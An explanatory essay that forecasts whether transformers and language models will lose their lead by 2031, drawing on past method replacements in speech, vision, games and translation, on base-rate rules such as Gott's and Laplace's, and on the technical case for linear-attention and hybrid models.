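### Speech recognition

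Many speech recognisers of the 1970s compared a spoken word with stored recordings, stretching or squeezing it in time to find the best match. The hidden Markov model, which replaced this method, treats speech as a series of hidden states, roughly the sounds of the language, each with its own probabilities of producing different acoustic measurements. The program looks for the series of states, and so the words, that best explains the recording.

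Mathematicians had worked out the model in the 1960s. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM applied it to speech in the mid-1970s, and by the late 1980s it was the standard method. A reasonable date for the change is 1988, when Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system recognised continuous speech from a vocabulary of about a thousand words without first adapting to the speaker. No single test measures the model's margin over templates. Translation later benefited from this work, since, as Och told Xconomy, the pioneers of statistical translation came from speech recognition.

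For the next two decades most recognisers used Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves, to connect each state with its acoustic measurements. Several groups tried neural networks for the same job around 1990, but the gains were too small for most researchers to switch. In 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that deeper networks did better. Two years later, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The new network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, so recognisers kept the hidden Markov model.

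In 2015 a system called Listen, Attend and Spell removed the hidden Markov model too, using one network to go directly from sound to letters. At the end of 2017 Google reported that an improved version made errors on 5.6% of words in voice searches, compared with 6.7% for its best conventional system. Developers had replaced the older method in two steps about six years apart, first the part that scored sounds and then the framework around it.

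### Image recognition

Before 2012, researchers built the best image recognition systems by hand-designing features, such as counts of edges pointing in each direction within a small patch, and then training a classifier, usually a support vector machine, to tell categories apart by those features. The main test was the ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

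AlexNet, a convolutional network from Toronto, cut the ImageNet error rate to 15.3% in 2012, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network with a similar layout in 1980, and LeCun had trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet was the same kind of network, but much larger. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on graphics chips, neither of which anyone could have used in 1989. For a year or two after AlexNet, some leading systems still used support vector machines to classify features that a network had learned.

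Convolutional networks kept improving, and by 2015 a version with residual connections had reduced the error to 3.6%. Vision transformers overtook them, but this was a much smaller change. In June 2021 a large vision transformer correctly classified 90.45% of ImageNet photographs with its first guess, while the best convolutional network had reached 90.2%. Later work made the two roughly equal again, so this is the weakest of the eleven changes.

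### Game playing

Chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s searched millions of possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on some 8,000 features.

The same approach worked badly in Go, where nobody could write a good scoring formula. In 2006 several researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many quick games to the end from each candidate move and spends more time on the moves that do well. Programs using it led computer Go by 2007. DeepMind's AlphaGo then added deep networks to the search to suggest moves and judge positions. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015.

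Arthur Samuel's draughts program adjusted its own scoring formula in the 1950s, long before machines could learn one well for chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's general successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing itself and in December 2017 beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with 28 wins and 72 draws. Critics said the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match under fairer conditions, published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

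Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by keeping their search and adopting a small neural network to evaluate positions. They removed the last of the hand-written evaluation formula in 2023. Combining search with the network put Stockfish back at the top of public chess tournaments, so the leading engine still uses the search half of the 1990s design.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

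Expert systems were the most commercially successful AI of the 1980s, and many people expected that to last. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules such as "if these conditions hold, conclude this". From 1980, Digital Equipment, then a leading computer maker, used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders. Estimates at the time put its savings at tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to build their own expert systems.

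Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invested more in the same family of methods. Its Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, was a ten-year plan to build computers around logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the consequences. The project was meant to lead to machines that could converse, translate and reason. Alarmed by it, the American and British governments started programmes of their own. By the time the project ended in 1992, it had spent roughly $400 million and its engineers had built working parallel computers. However, ordinary processors had become fast enough to make the special hardware unattractive, and the intended applications had not appeared.

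Expert systems fared little better, and their market shrank sharply from about 1987. The usual explanation is that people had to extract every rule from an expert, write it down and keep it consistent with thousands of others, a problem *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Hao found the aftermath in the abstracts of AI papers, where "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most among the hundred most common words, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Her archive starts in 1993, so it misses the beginning of the decline.

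Companies stopped investing in expert systems because they cost too much to maintain. No rival method had beaten them at configuring computers or diagnosing infections, and machine learning became the field's main approach about a decade later. Language models could also lose favour because of cost or disappointment. But the claim that today's techniques will be displaced by December 2031 would still be false if the best systems continued to depend on language models.

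### Eleven replacements and two counts

The table leaves out expert systems, because they had no common test on which a successor overtook them.

| Change | Idea in print | Direct forerunner | Took the lead | Margin at the time (new method first) | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: rules to statistics | 1949 | 1988 | 2005 at the latest | 51.3 to 10.8 BLEU, Arabic | A few rules, for a time |
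| Translation: statistics to recurrent networks | 1990s | 2014 | 2016 | 60% fewer errors in Google's test | Training on translated texts |
| Translation: recurrent networks to transformers | 2014 | 2017 | 2017 | 28.4 to 26.4 BLEU, German | Attention, encoder and decoder |
| Speech: templates to hidden Markov models | 1960s | 1975 | About 1988 | No common test | Flexible matching in time |
| Speech: Gaussian mixtures to deep networks | About 1990 | 2009 | 2011 | 18.5% to 27.4% word errors | Hidden Markov models |
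| Speech: hidden Markov models to a single network | 2006 | 2015 | 2017 | 5.6% to 6.7% word errors | Deep networks |
| Images: designed features to convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 15.3% to 26.2% errors | Labelled data sets |
| Images: convolutional networks to transformers | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 90.45% to 90.2% correct | Most of the training method |
| Go: written evaluation to Monte Carlo tree search | 1993 | 2006 | 2007 | No agreed figure | Hand-written move patterns |
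| Go: written patterns to deep networks | 1994 | 2014 | 2015 | 494 of 495 games | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Chess: written to learned evaluation | 1950s | 2016 | 2017 | 155 wins to 6, in the longer match | Search |

The first count is the share of five-year windows that contain a replacement. The years from 1981 to 2025 divide into nine windows per field, or 36 across the four fields. Ten of the 36 (28%) contain at least one replacement. Starting a window in every year from 1981 to 2021 gives almost the same share, 48 of 164 (29%).

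That average combines two very different periods. Only 2 of the 20 windows before 2006 contain a change, compared with 8 of the 16 from 2006 on. The later changes are also far from independent. Five of them are the arrival of neural networks in different fields or games, and could fairly be counted as a single event that took six years to spread.

The second count is the share of winning methods that researchers had already published when the window opened. With the nine fixed windows, seven of the eleven methods had a direct forerunner in print by then. This figure depends a good deal on where the windows start and end. The vision transformer, for instance, counts as already published because its paper came out about ten weeks before the 2021 window opened. Each change falls inside five different five-year windows, depending on the starting year, and averaging over all of them lowers the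 share to 45%. Using the date of the original idea instead raises the share to 95%.

At the start of nearly all these windows, the next method's central idea was already in the literature, along with many others that never led anywhere. The paper that made the idea work had already been published in a little less than half of them. So a forecaster in 2026 can't rule out a successor by 2031 just because nobody has yet published a convincing one.

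Methods took a median of two years to go from direct forerunner to first place. Eight of the 11 took two years or less, and all eight reached first place in 2007 or later, when researchers already had large data sets, fast chips and shared tests. The other three took 13, 17 and 23 years, largely because they needed data and computing power that did not exist when researchers proposed them.

Astral Codex Ten argues that new paradigms have been useful once extra scale stopped improving results under the old one, and that laboratories won't risk a new one before then. Image recognition in 2012 fits this well, because the older methods had almost stopped improving on ImageNet. Translation in 2017 doesn't fit, because recurrent networks had led for only a year and were still improving when the transformer passed them. The researchers who developed the transformer worked at the company that had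 just put recurrent networks into its product. Trying a new design cost little then, since even the larger transformer trained in a few days. A trial at the scale of a current frontier model would cost vastly more, so the rule may be more accurate in future than it was in 2017.

### The answer depends on the layer

The number of times AI has replaced its main technique depends on which layer of the technology is counted. Nothing has displaced deep learning in any of the four fields since each adopted it, but network designs have changed three times in those periods.

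| What gets replaced | Windows examined | Windows with a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, since each field adopted it | 11 | 0 |
| One network design by another, over the same windows | 11 | 3 |
| Any main method, since 1981 | 36 | 10 |
| The training recipe for language models, since 2016 | 2 | 2 |

Training recipes change fastest. In 2018 developers began to pre-train a language model on general text and then adapt it separately to each task. After 2020 they increasingly gave instructions to one general model instead, which made most of that adaptation unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten dates human feedback to 2022 and reasoning at the time of use to 2024. Both mostly added to the recipe rather than replacing parts of it.

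By contrast, no other way of training large neural networks has replaced gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment of weights behind all deep learning. Researchers have used it since the 1980s, though it was out of fashion for part of that time. The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eleven windows all cover one method's success over the same fifteen years.

Some changes are hard to assign to any layer. By 2024, general-purpose language models were among the best entries in the annual translation contest for most language pairs, ahead of many systems built only for translation. Both kinds of system were transformers, but someone who trains translation systems might well say that the main technique had changed. Counting this change would raise the total from 10 windows to 11, or 31% of the windows.

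### Do historians choose the paradigms afterwards?

Many histories of AI call these changes paradigm shifts, a term from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions. A paradigm in this sense is the set of theories and methods that a research community accepts and works from. One objection to counting paradigm shifts is that people decide where each paradigm begins and ends after they know which method won, so the count reflects their choices.

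Recent histories strongly support the objection. *Space AI* (2025) ends the era of symbolic AI in the 1980s, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts that era between the 1970s and the 1990s. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) says the symbolic view dominated the whole second half of the twentieth century and treats Deep Blue's victory as its landmark success. *Space AI* lists the same victory among the achievements of the machine learning era. Given how Deep Blue worked, it is more accurate to call the victory a success for symbolic AI.

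Authors also disagree about how many shifts there have been. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names three foundational paradigms: symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. By that count, the transformer was not a new paradigm. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes both the arrival of neural networks in the 2010s and the transformer in 2017 as paradigm shifts. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) calls the transformer a new paradigm within deep learning, in a "limited but substantive" sense. A forecaster could therefore count one shift since 2000 or several, depending on the definition used.

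People can also overstate in hindsight how long a method was dominant. When Wu and colleagues replaced Google's statistical translation system in 2016, they wrote that statistical translation had been dominant "for decades". It had long been the main approach in research, but Google used a licensed rule-based system until about 2007.

The decade-by-decade list in Hao's article matches the four fields less well. It says the dominant technique was Bayesian networks in the 1990s, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and support vector machines in the 2000s. Support vector machines did lead image recognition in the 2000s, but speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, translation programs used phrase statistics and chess programs used hand-written formulas. Bayesian networks led none of the four fields, unless hidden Markov models count as a simple type of Bayesian network.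 The list may describe what AI researchers wrote papers about, but it gives little reason to expect a new dominant technique every ten years.

This objection applies less to the eleven replacements, because identifying each one depends on naming two methods and checking which was ahead. In most cases, people at the time compared the same two methods. IBM measured Candide against Systran twelve years before statistical translation clearly won, and Microsoft published the error rates of both speech systems side by side.

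The four fields counted here are well known partly because deep learning transformed them, so they probably make replacement look more common than it is across AI as a whole. Replacement has been rarer in Boolean satisfiability, where programs look for a combination of true and false values that meets a long list of logical conditions. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs. The leading method dates from 1996, took first place around 2001 and still held it in 2025. Adding this field would change the first count from 10 of 36 windows (28%) to 11 of 45 (24%).

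## What odds does a technique's age give it?

A count of past replacements gives every technique the same odds of being replaced, whether it took the lead last year or forty years ago. Many people think age should matter, because a method that has lasted a long time seems likely to last a good while longer. A simple rule based on this idea gives the transformer about a 36% chance of losing its lead within five years, though modest changes in the assumptions can halve that figure or raise it by half.

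### Gott's rule

The rule comes from *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, which the Princeton astrophysicist Gott published in *Nature* in 1993. He had first used it in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. Because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, he saw an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of that life was over, the Wall had three times its age left, or 24 years. If three quarters was over, it had a third of its age left, or two years and eight months. Gott later recalled in *New Scientist* that he told a friend the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between those two lengths of time. It came down twenty years later, within the range he gave.

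The same reasoning gives a formula for techniques. Suppose a technique is T years old and someone looks at it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the technique ends exactly t years from now, that share is T / (T + t), and if it ends sooner, the share is larger. A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 is larger than T / (T + t) with probability 1 − T / (T + t), so

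P(ends within t years) = t / (T + t)

| Technique | Dated from | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 2024 | About 2.2 | 69% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 36% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 24% |
| Networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | 40 | 11% |

Setting t equal to T gives one half, so the median remaining life of anything is its present age. People often call this Lindy's Law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians reckoned a show that had run for two years would probably run for two more.

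Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, contrasts technologies with people, who are more likely to die in the next year when old than when young, and with radioactive atoms, whose chance of decaying does not change with age. Cook treats a technology's risk of ending as inversely proportional to its age. Under Gott's formula, the risk is 1/T per year for a technology T years old, so it is about 11% a year for the transformer now and would be about 7% if the transformer reached fourteen.

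### A new paradigm can arrive without ending the old one

In the Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate when the next one will come. Language models and transformers appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait nine more years for something equally revolutionary, and sixteen for something as revolutionary as deep learning. These waits are medians. Under the rule, the chance that the next breakthrough comes within t years is t / (T + t), where T is the age of the last comparable one. That chance reaches one in four at t = T/3, which is three years for the next transformer and a little over five for the next deep learning. Both are less than half the median wait because the rule puts a lot of its probability on early dates and spreads the rest very far into the future.

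Alexander is answering people who think that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, so he only has to estimate when that paradigm will arrive. A forecast of replacement must also allow time for the new method to take over. If that takes three years from publication, a successor that is to be central by the end of 2031 must appear within about two years, and the chance of that is 2 / (9 + 2), or 18%. If it takes two years, the median in the four fields examined earlier, the chance is 25%. If it takes five years, the time between the transformer and ChatGPT, the successor would have to exist already. Alexander expects the next takeover to be quicker, because most of those five years went into building larger models.

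But the successor may well exist already. In a little under half of the historical cases, researchers had published the winning method's direct forerunner before the five-year window opened. Alexander also expects laboratories to have several proposals "lying around" for when larger language models stop improving.

With a three-year lag, a successor published in 2024 or 2025 would not have taken over yet, so the transformer's continued lead is not evidence that no such successor exists. A forecaster can infer only that none appeared in the transformer's first six years. To take over by the deadline, a successor must appear in the five years after that, and the chance is 5 / (6 + 5), or 45%. About 33 points come from methods already in print and 12 from methods still to come. The 18% is therefore right only for someone who has examined the published rivals and ruled all of them out.

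If we count the nine years as the transformer's time in the lead, the original 36% needs no correction for lag, because the time a rival takes to rise is already part of how long leaders last. This reading fits the technique claim better, although the transformer took the lead in some fields several years after 2017.

### Laplace's rule and a constant rate

An older method, the rule of succession, gives nearly the same answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1) / (N + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains this as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then taking the share of days with a sunrise.

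For the transformer, each year without a replacement counts as a sunrise. After nine of them, the chance of getting through a tenth is 10/11, the chance of then getting through an eleventh is 11/12, and so on. Over five years the product is

10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 = 10/15

so the chance of a replacement is 1 − 10/15, or 33%. Counting in months instead of years gives 35.5%, and as the steps become shorter the answer approaches Gott's 35.7%. It is awkward that the choice of step matters at all. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction, and when the event has not yet happened their version comes out the same as Gott's formula.

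Before any evidence comes in, Laplace's rule gives the event an implausible 50% chance of happening in the first year, which Davidson calculates implies a 91% chance within ten years. Someone using it in the summer of 2017 would have given the new transformer a 50% chance of being displaced by the next summer. Nine years of survival have removed most of that error, but not all. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule's high starting estimate typically makes it overestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

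The other standard method assumes that replacements arrive at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of at least one within five years is then

1 − exp(−5r)

and everything depends on r. The eleven replacements counted earlier took place over 180 field-years (four fields for 45 years each), which gives r = 0.061 and a chance of 26%. Counting only the years since 2006 raises the chance to 43%, and counting only changes of network design since each field adopted deep learning lowers it to 24%.

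If a technique's death rate is constant and known, its age doesn't change its odds. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, showed that Lindy's Law can still hold when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose half of all new techniques are fragile, with a yearly death rate of 0.3, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 0.03. A new technique of unknown type has about a 46% chance of ending within five years. Most of the fragile ones are gone after nine years, so a technique that has lasted that long is probably sturdy, and its chance of ending within the next five years is only about 19%. Techniques don't become sturdier with age here, but the longer one survives, the more likely it is to have been sturdy from the start.

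Ord's result helps show what Gott's formula assumes. If a forecaster considers every death rate equally likely before learning that a technique has survived T years, the chance that it ends within t more years is exactly t / (T + t). A forecaster who knows more about the rate should get a different answer.

### Is the rule valid for something whose age is known?

The physicist Carlton Caves makes this objection in detail in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He accepts that if someone comes across a thing in progress and doesn't know when it began, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. But they can't use this to predict how much longer it will last without knowing its age, and once they learn its age, the argument from a random moment stops applying. Caves argues that they should instead start with what they already believed about how long such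 things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the current age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

One of his examples is a stranger celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. These odds aren't believable, because we know roughly how long people live.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula, Gott should have expected to profit from these bets, but he declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so he would have won every bet.

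In *Space Longevity*, Gott followed the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his *Nature* paper came out. His formula gave each of them a 95% chance of staying in office for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they had already served, and 94.55% did, with one case still undecided. This close match is only weak support for applying the rule to the transformer. Caves agrees that the formula works on average across a large group chosen without regard to age, as the leaders were, but a forecaster looking at the transformer has one case and knows its age.

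A further problem is that people don't ask about a technique's future at random moments. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that if the number of people interested in a question grows exponentially, half of all those who ever ask it will do so within the last doubling. By this reasoning, if interest in the fate of transformers doubles every two years, they have an even chance of lasting two more years. Under Caves's correction, neither this argument nor Gott's original one applies when the observer knows the thing's age, as with transformers.

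A narrower case for the formula remains. Caves calls it the "best bet" when a forecaster can identify no natural time scale. Techniques fall somewhere between that situation and the example of the dogs. The replaced methods in the four fields had led for between about one year and 23 years, which gives a forecaster some information about typical lifetimes, but nothing equivalent to a dog's known lifespan.

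Caves offers a compromise for such cases. He lets the yearly risk of ending be

(1/T) × (T/τ)^β

where τ (tau) is a typical time scale and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0 this is Gott's rule, and with β at 1 it is a constant rate of 1/τ. For *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of another 123 years. A constant rate with a time scale of 60 years gives 13%, and β = 1/2 gives about 30%. For the transformer, with τ set at the 16 years implied by the historical count, the chance of ending within five years is 36% under Gott's rule, 26% at a constant rate and 31% in between. Caves's objection is right in principle, but here it moves the estimate by only about ten points, because nine years is an unremarkable age for a leading technique.

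### When does the clock start?

The choice of starting date makes a larger difference. The technique claim concerns language models, which Alexander dates, like the transformer, to 2017. Starting instead in 2018, when developers began pre-training transformers on general text, gives a 38% chance that the technique ends by the deadline. Starting in 2020, when they began giving instructions to one general model, gives 45%, and starting with ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 56%. Neural networks of some kind have existed for about seventy years, since the 1950s, which gives them only a 7% chance of ending by then. Each date marks a real event and the formula doesn't help to choose between them, so the forecaster has to decide first what exactly would be replaced.

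Gott's formula also doesn't distinguish between losing the lead and falling out of use altogether. Transformers have been in use since 2017 and became the best translation systems that same year, so the formula gives both outcomes a 36% chance. They can't be equally likely, because a method can lose the lead and remain in wide use, as convolutional networks did. If 36% is a fair estimate for losing the lead, the estimate for falling out of use should be well below it.

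### Counting research instead of years

Davidson developed his semi-informative priors to address two of these weaknesses, the implausible starting probability in Laplace's rule and its reliance on calendar time. He wanted to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence, but his framework suits anything people are working towards but haven't yet achieved.

The forecaster chooses four things: what counts as one trial, when the trials began, the chance of success on the first trial, and how firmly to hold that first estimate. Davidson expresses the firmness as a number v of imaginary past successes. If the first trial had a chance of 1/N and n trials have since failed, the chance on the next trial is

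1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. To find a more sensible N, Davidson looked at ambitious research projects, past technologies that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on about 300 for a year of AI research. This change alone reduced the chance of general intelligence by 2036 from 20% under Laplace's rule to about 4%.

The historical count suggests an N of about 16 for replacing a leading technique. With v at 1, nine years of survival lower the yearly chance from 1/16 to 1/25, and the chance over the next five years is 17%. But a v of 1 treats the starting estimate as little more than a guess, when it is based on eleven actual replacements. Setting v at 11 gives 26%, the same as the constant rate. The higher figure seems better supported, provided the four fields are a fair comparison for general-purpose AI.

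A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that no trial is clearly the first. That is at least as true of attempts to replace the transformer, which began soon after it appeared and have never stopped. Davidson defends the model by arguing that nobody has to take the trials literally, because the result depends much more on the chosen inputs than on the model's form.

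The odds can depend on effort if a trial is defined as a researcher-year, meaning one year of one researcher's work, instead of a calendar year. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over the two decades before Davidson wrote, far faster than American research as a whole. If that growth continues, the five years to 2031 will contain slightly more than half of all the AI research done between 2017 and 2031. If each researcher-year also has the same unknown chance of producing the transformer's successor, Gott's formula gives a 54% chance of a successor by 2031, instead of the 36% it gives with calendar years.

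That is probably too high, because discoveries tend to become harder as a field advances. Davidson uses a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers L and the level of technology A:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here δ (delta) is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which suggests that φ is less than 1. If φ is below 1, each further 1% of progress takes more work than the last. Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research ever done in the field, rather than as a fixed amount of work. When research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and the estimate for the transformer returns to 36%.

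Alexander reaches much the same conclusion without the model. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He argues that AI research is growing unusually fast and that AI systems will soon add to it, so the next advance should come sooner than Lindy's Law implies.

His argument is better at explaining why new ideas arrive than why old ones are replaced. Researchers who improve language models also make them harder to replace. If most of the additional researchers work on language models, faster growth in research could keep the transformer in the lead longer.

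## Is the transformer being replaced?

So far, developers are replacing only parts of the transformer. Since late 2025, several large language models have used ordinary attention in only about a quarter of their layers and a cheaper operation in the others. One of them, Kimi K3, took first place in a public ranking of coding models in July 2026. All of these models still learn by predicting text, so their success is better evidence about the future of the transformer than about the future of language models.

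### What attention costs

The case for replacing attention is mainly about the computing resources it uses. Suppose a model has read "Anna lost her" and is now processing the word "her". Real models use queries, keys and values of about a hundred numbers each, but this example uses two. The query for "her" is (2, 0). The model multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score for that key. It divides each score by √2, because the keys have two entries. Then it raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these powers by their total, which gives weights that sum to one.

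| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.768 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | (0, 10) |
| her | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.187 | (0, 0) |

Adding up the values in these proportions gives about (7.7, 0.5), which is mostly Anna's value. The network has now attached information about Anna to the word "her".

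The model compares each token with itself and with every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. Doubling the length roughly quadruples that number, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000.

Memory use grows more slowly. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when the model adds a new token, so the model stores them in a key–value cache instead of computing them again. A typical transformer with 70 billion parameters (weights) has 80 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, every token adds 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes. A million tokens therefore need about 328 gigabytes, which is close to the 320 that Dubach gives and more than most AI chips can hold.

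This hardly matters for short texts, because most of the computation happens in other parts of the network, where the amount per token does not depend on the text's length. It matters much more for agents and reasoning models, which read and write very long texts.

### What the lower bounds prove

Faster software can't avoid attention's quadratic running time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture, is right. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved this, even for approximate answers. The hypothesis is roughly that, in the worst case, no program can solve Boolean satisfiability, a problem that arises in checking chip designs, much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n true-or-false values.

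The same paper gives a way to approximate attention in linear time by replacing the exponential with a polynomial. However, a closer approximation needs a higher-order polynomial, and the computation required grows exponentially with the order.

*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) shows that, under the same hypothesis, replacing attention with something substantially faster rules out some tasks that a transformer can do. In one such task, a model receives n documents and must determine whether any two are more alike than a given threshold. Each document is represented as a list of ones and zeros recording which key words it contains, and the similarity of two documents depends on the angle between their lists. One attention unit, with a small network before and after it, can do this task. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm whose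 running time grows substantially more slowly than n² can do it for every large input.

Dubach cites the proof by Duman Keles and colleagues as evidence that the transformer's worst properties are structural. Alman and Yu's theorem is more of an argument for keeping attention, since the alternatives that use less compute can't do the task. Dubach considers this theorem the strongest mathematical argument for combining attention with other methods.

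The theorems also allow many kinds of successor. They concern the hardest possible inputs at very large sizes, and ordinary documents may be much easier. A fast model could make up some of the difference by writing out more intermediate steps, because the limit applies to the total computing time. The theorems don't rule out a better design that also takes quadratic time, or a model with attention in only some of its layers.

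*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) reports that the subquadratic alternatives, which need less computation, have so far all lost accuracy as models grow. This is an observation about existing designs and does not follow from the theorems.

### A memory of fixed size

Most of these alternatives replace the growing cache with a memory that stays the same size. Linear attention is the simplest version. If the model drops the exponential and uses the raw scores as weights, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens. The same sum can be written as (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q. The part in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the model can build it up as it reads:

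Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here S is a table of numbers called the state, and o is the output. Each new token changes the numbers in the table but not its size, so the millionth token takes as much computation as the thousandth.

The difficulty is exact recall. In a small example, each key has two entries and each value is a single number. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 7), and using either key as the query returns the right value. Storing 3 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the state to (6.8, 9.4), and the first key then returns 6.8 instead of 5. The values interfere because the third key overlaps with the others, and only two keys can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the limit is 128 keys. Ordinary attention avoids this interference by storing every key and value separately.

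Newer designs manage the limited space more carefully. Under the delta rule, the model first looks up what the state already returns for a new key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor that lets old content fade. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, lets different parts of the memory fade at different speeds. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives its update, which in the notation used here is

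Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

where D holds the decay factors and β sets how strongly the model writes the correction. If all the factors in D are equal, the formula becomes that of Gated DeltaNet.

With no decay and β at 1, this rule makes the third key in the example return exactly 3, but the first key now returns 1.64. Better rules for writing to the table let the model control which information is lost, but they don't make the table larger. In Kimi K3, each head's state is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Ordinary attention with heads of that width could store the keys and values of only 64 tokens in the same space.

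State-space models came from control engineering and arrived at nearly the same place. They update a state h of fixed size from each input x and compute an output y from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In early state-space models, A, B and C were the same for every token. In Mamba, published by Albert Gu and Tri Dao in 2023, they depend on the current token, so the model can keep a name and let a filler word fade. Dubach recounts that a year later Gu and Dao showed that state-space models and a form of attention are two ways of describing the same computation.

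The recurrent networks that transformers displaced also had a fixed-size memory, but they passed it through a nonlinear function at every step, so each step had to wait for the one before. The newer designs use only multiplication and addition to update the memory from one step to the next, so a program can regroup these operations and process long stretches of text in parallel during training.

### Hybrid models

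A hybrid model uses a fixed-size memory in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest. The fixed-memory layers track the general course of the text, and the attention layers can retrieve an exact name or number from far back. Computation still grows with the square of the text's length, because the attention layers compare every pair of tokens. But with attention in one layer out of four, the quadratic part of the computation and the cache are each about a quarter as large as they would be with attention in every layer.

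*Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, provides the most useful comparison, because the laboratory trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid had three KDA layers for every attention layer. It was a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few are active at a time, so it used only 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic multiple-choice questions, and the full-attention model scored 47.2, according to the paper. A third model, with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA, scored 47.9.

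The hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot ran these tests itself, on a model of moderate size. Still, the hybrid was both more efficient and more accurate, which is a better result than earlier attempts at efficient attention would suggest.

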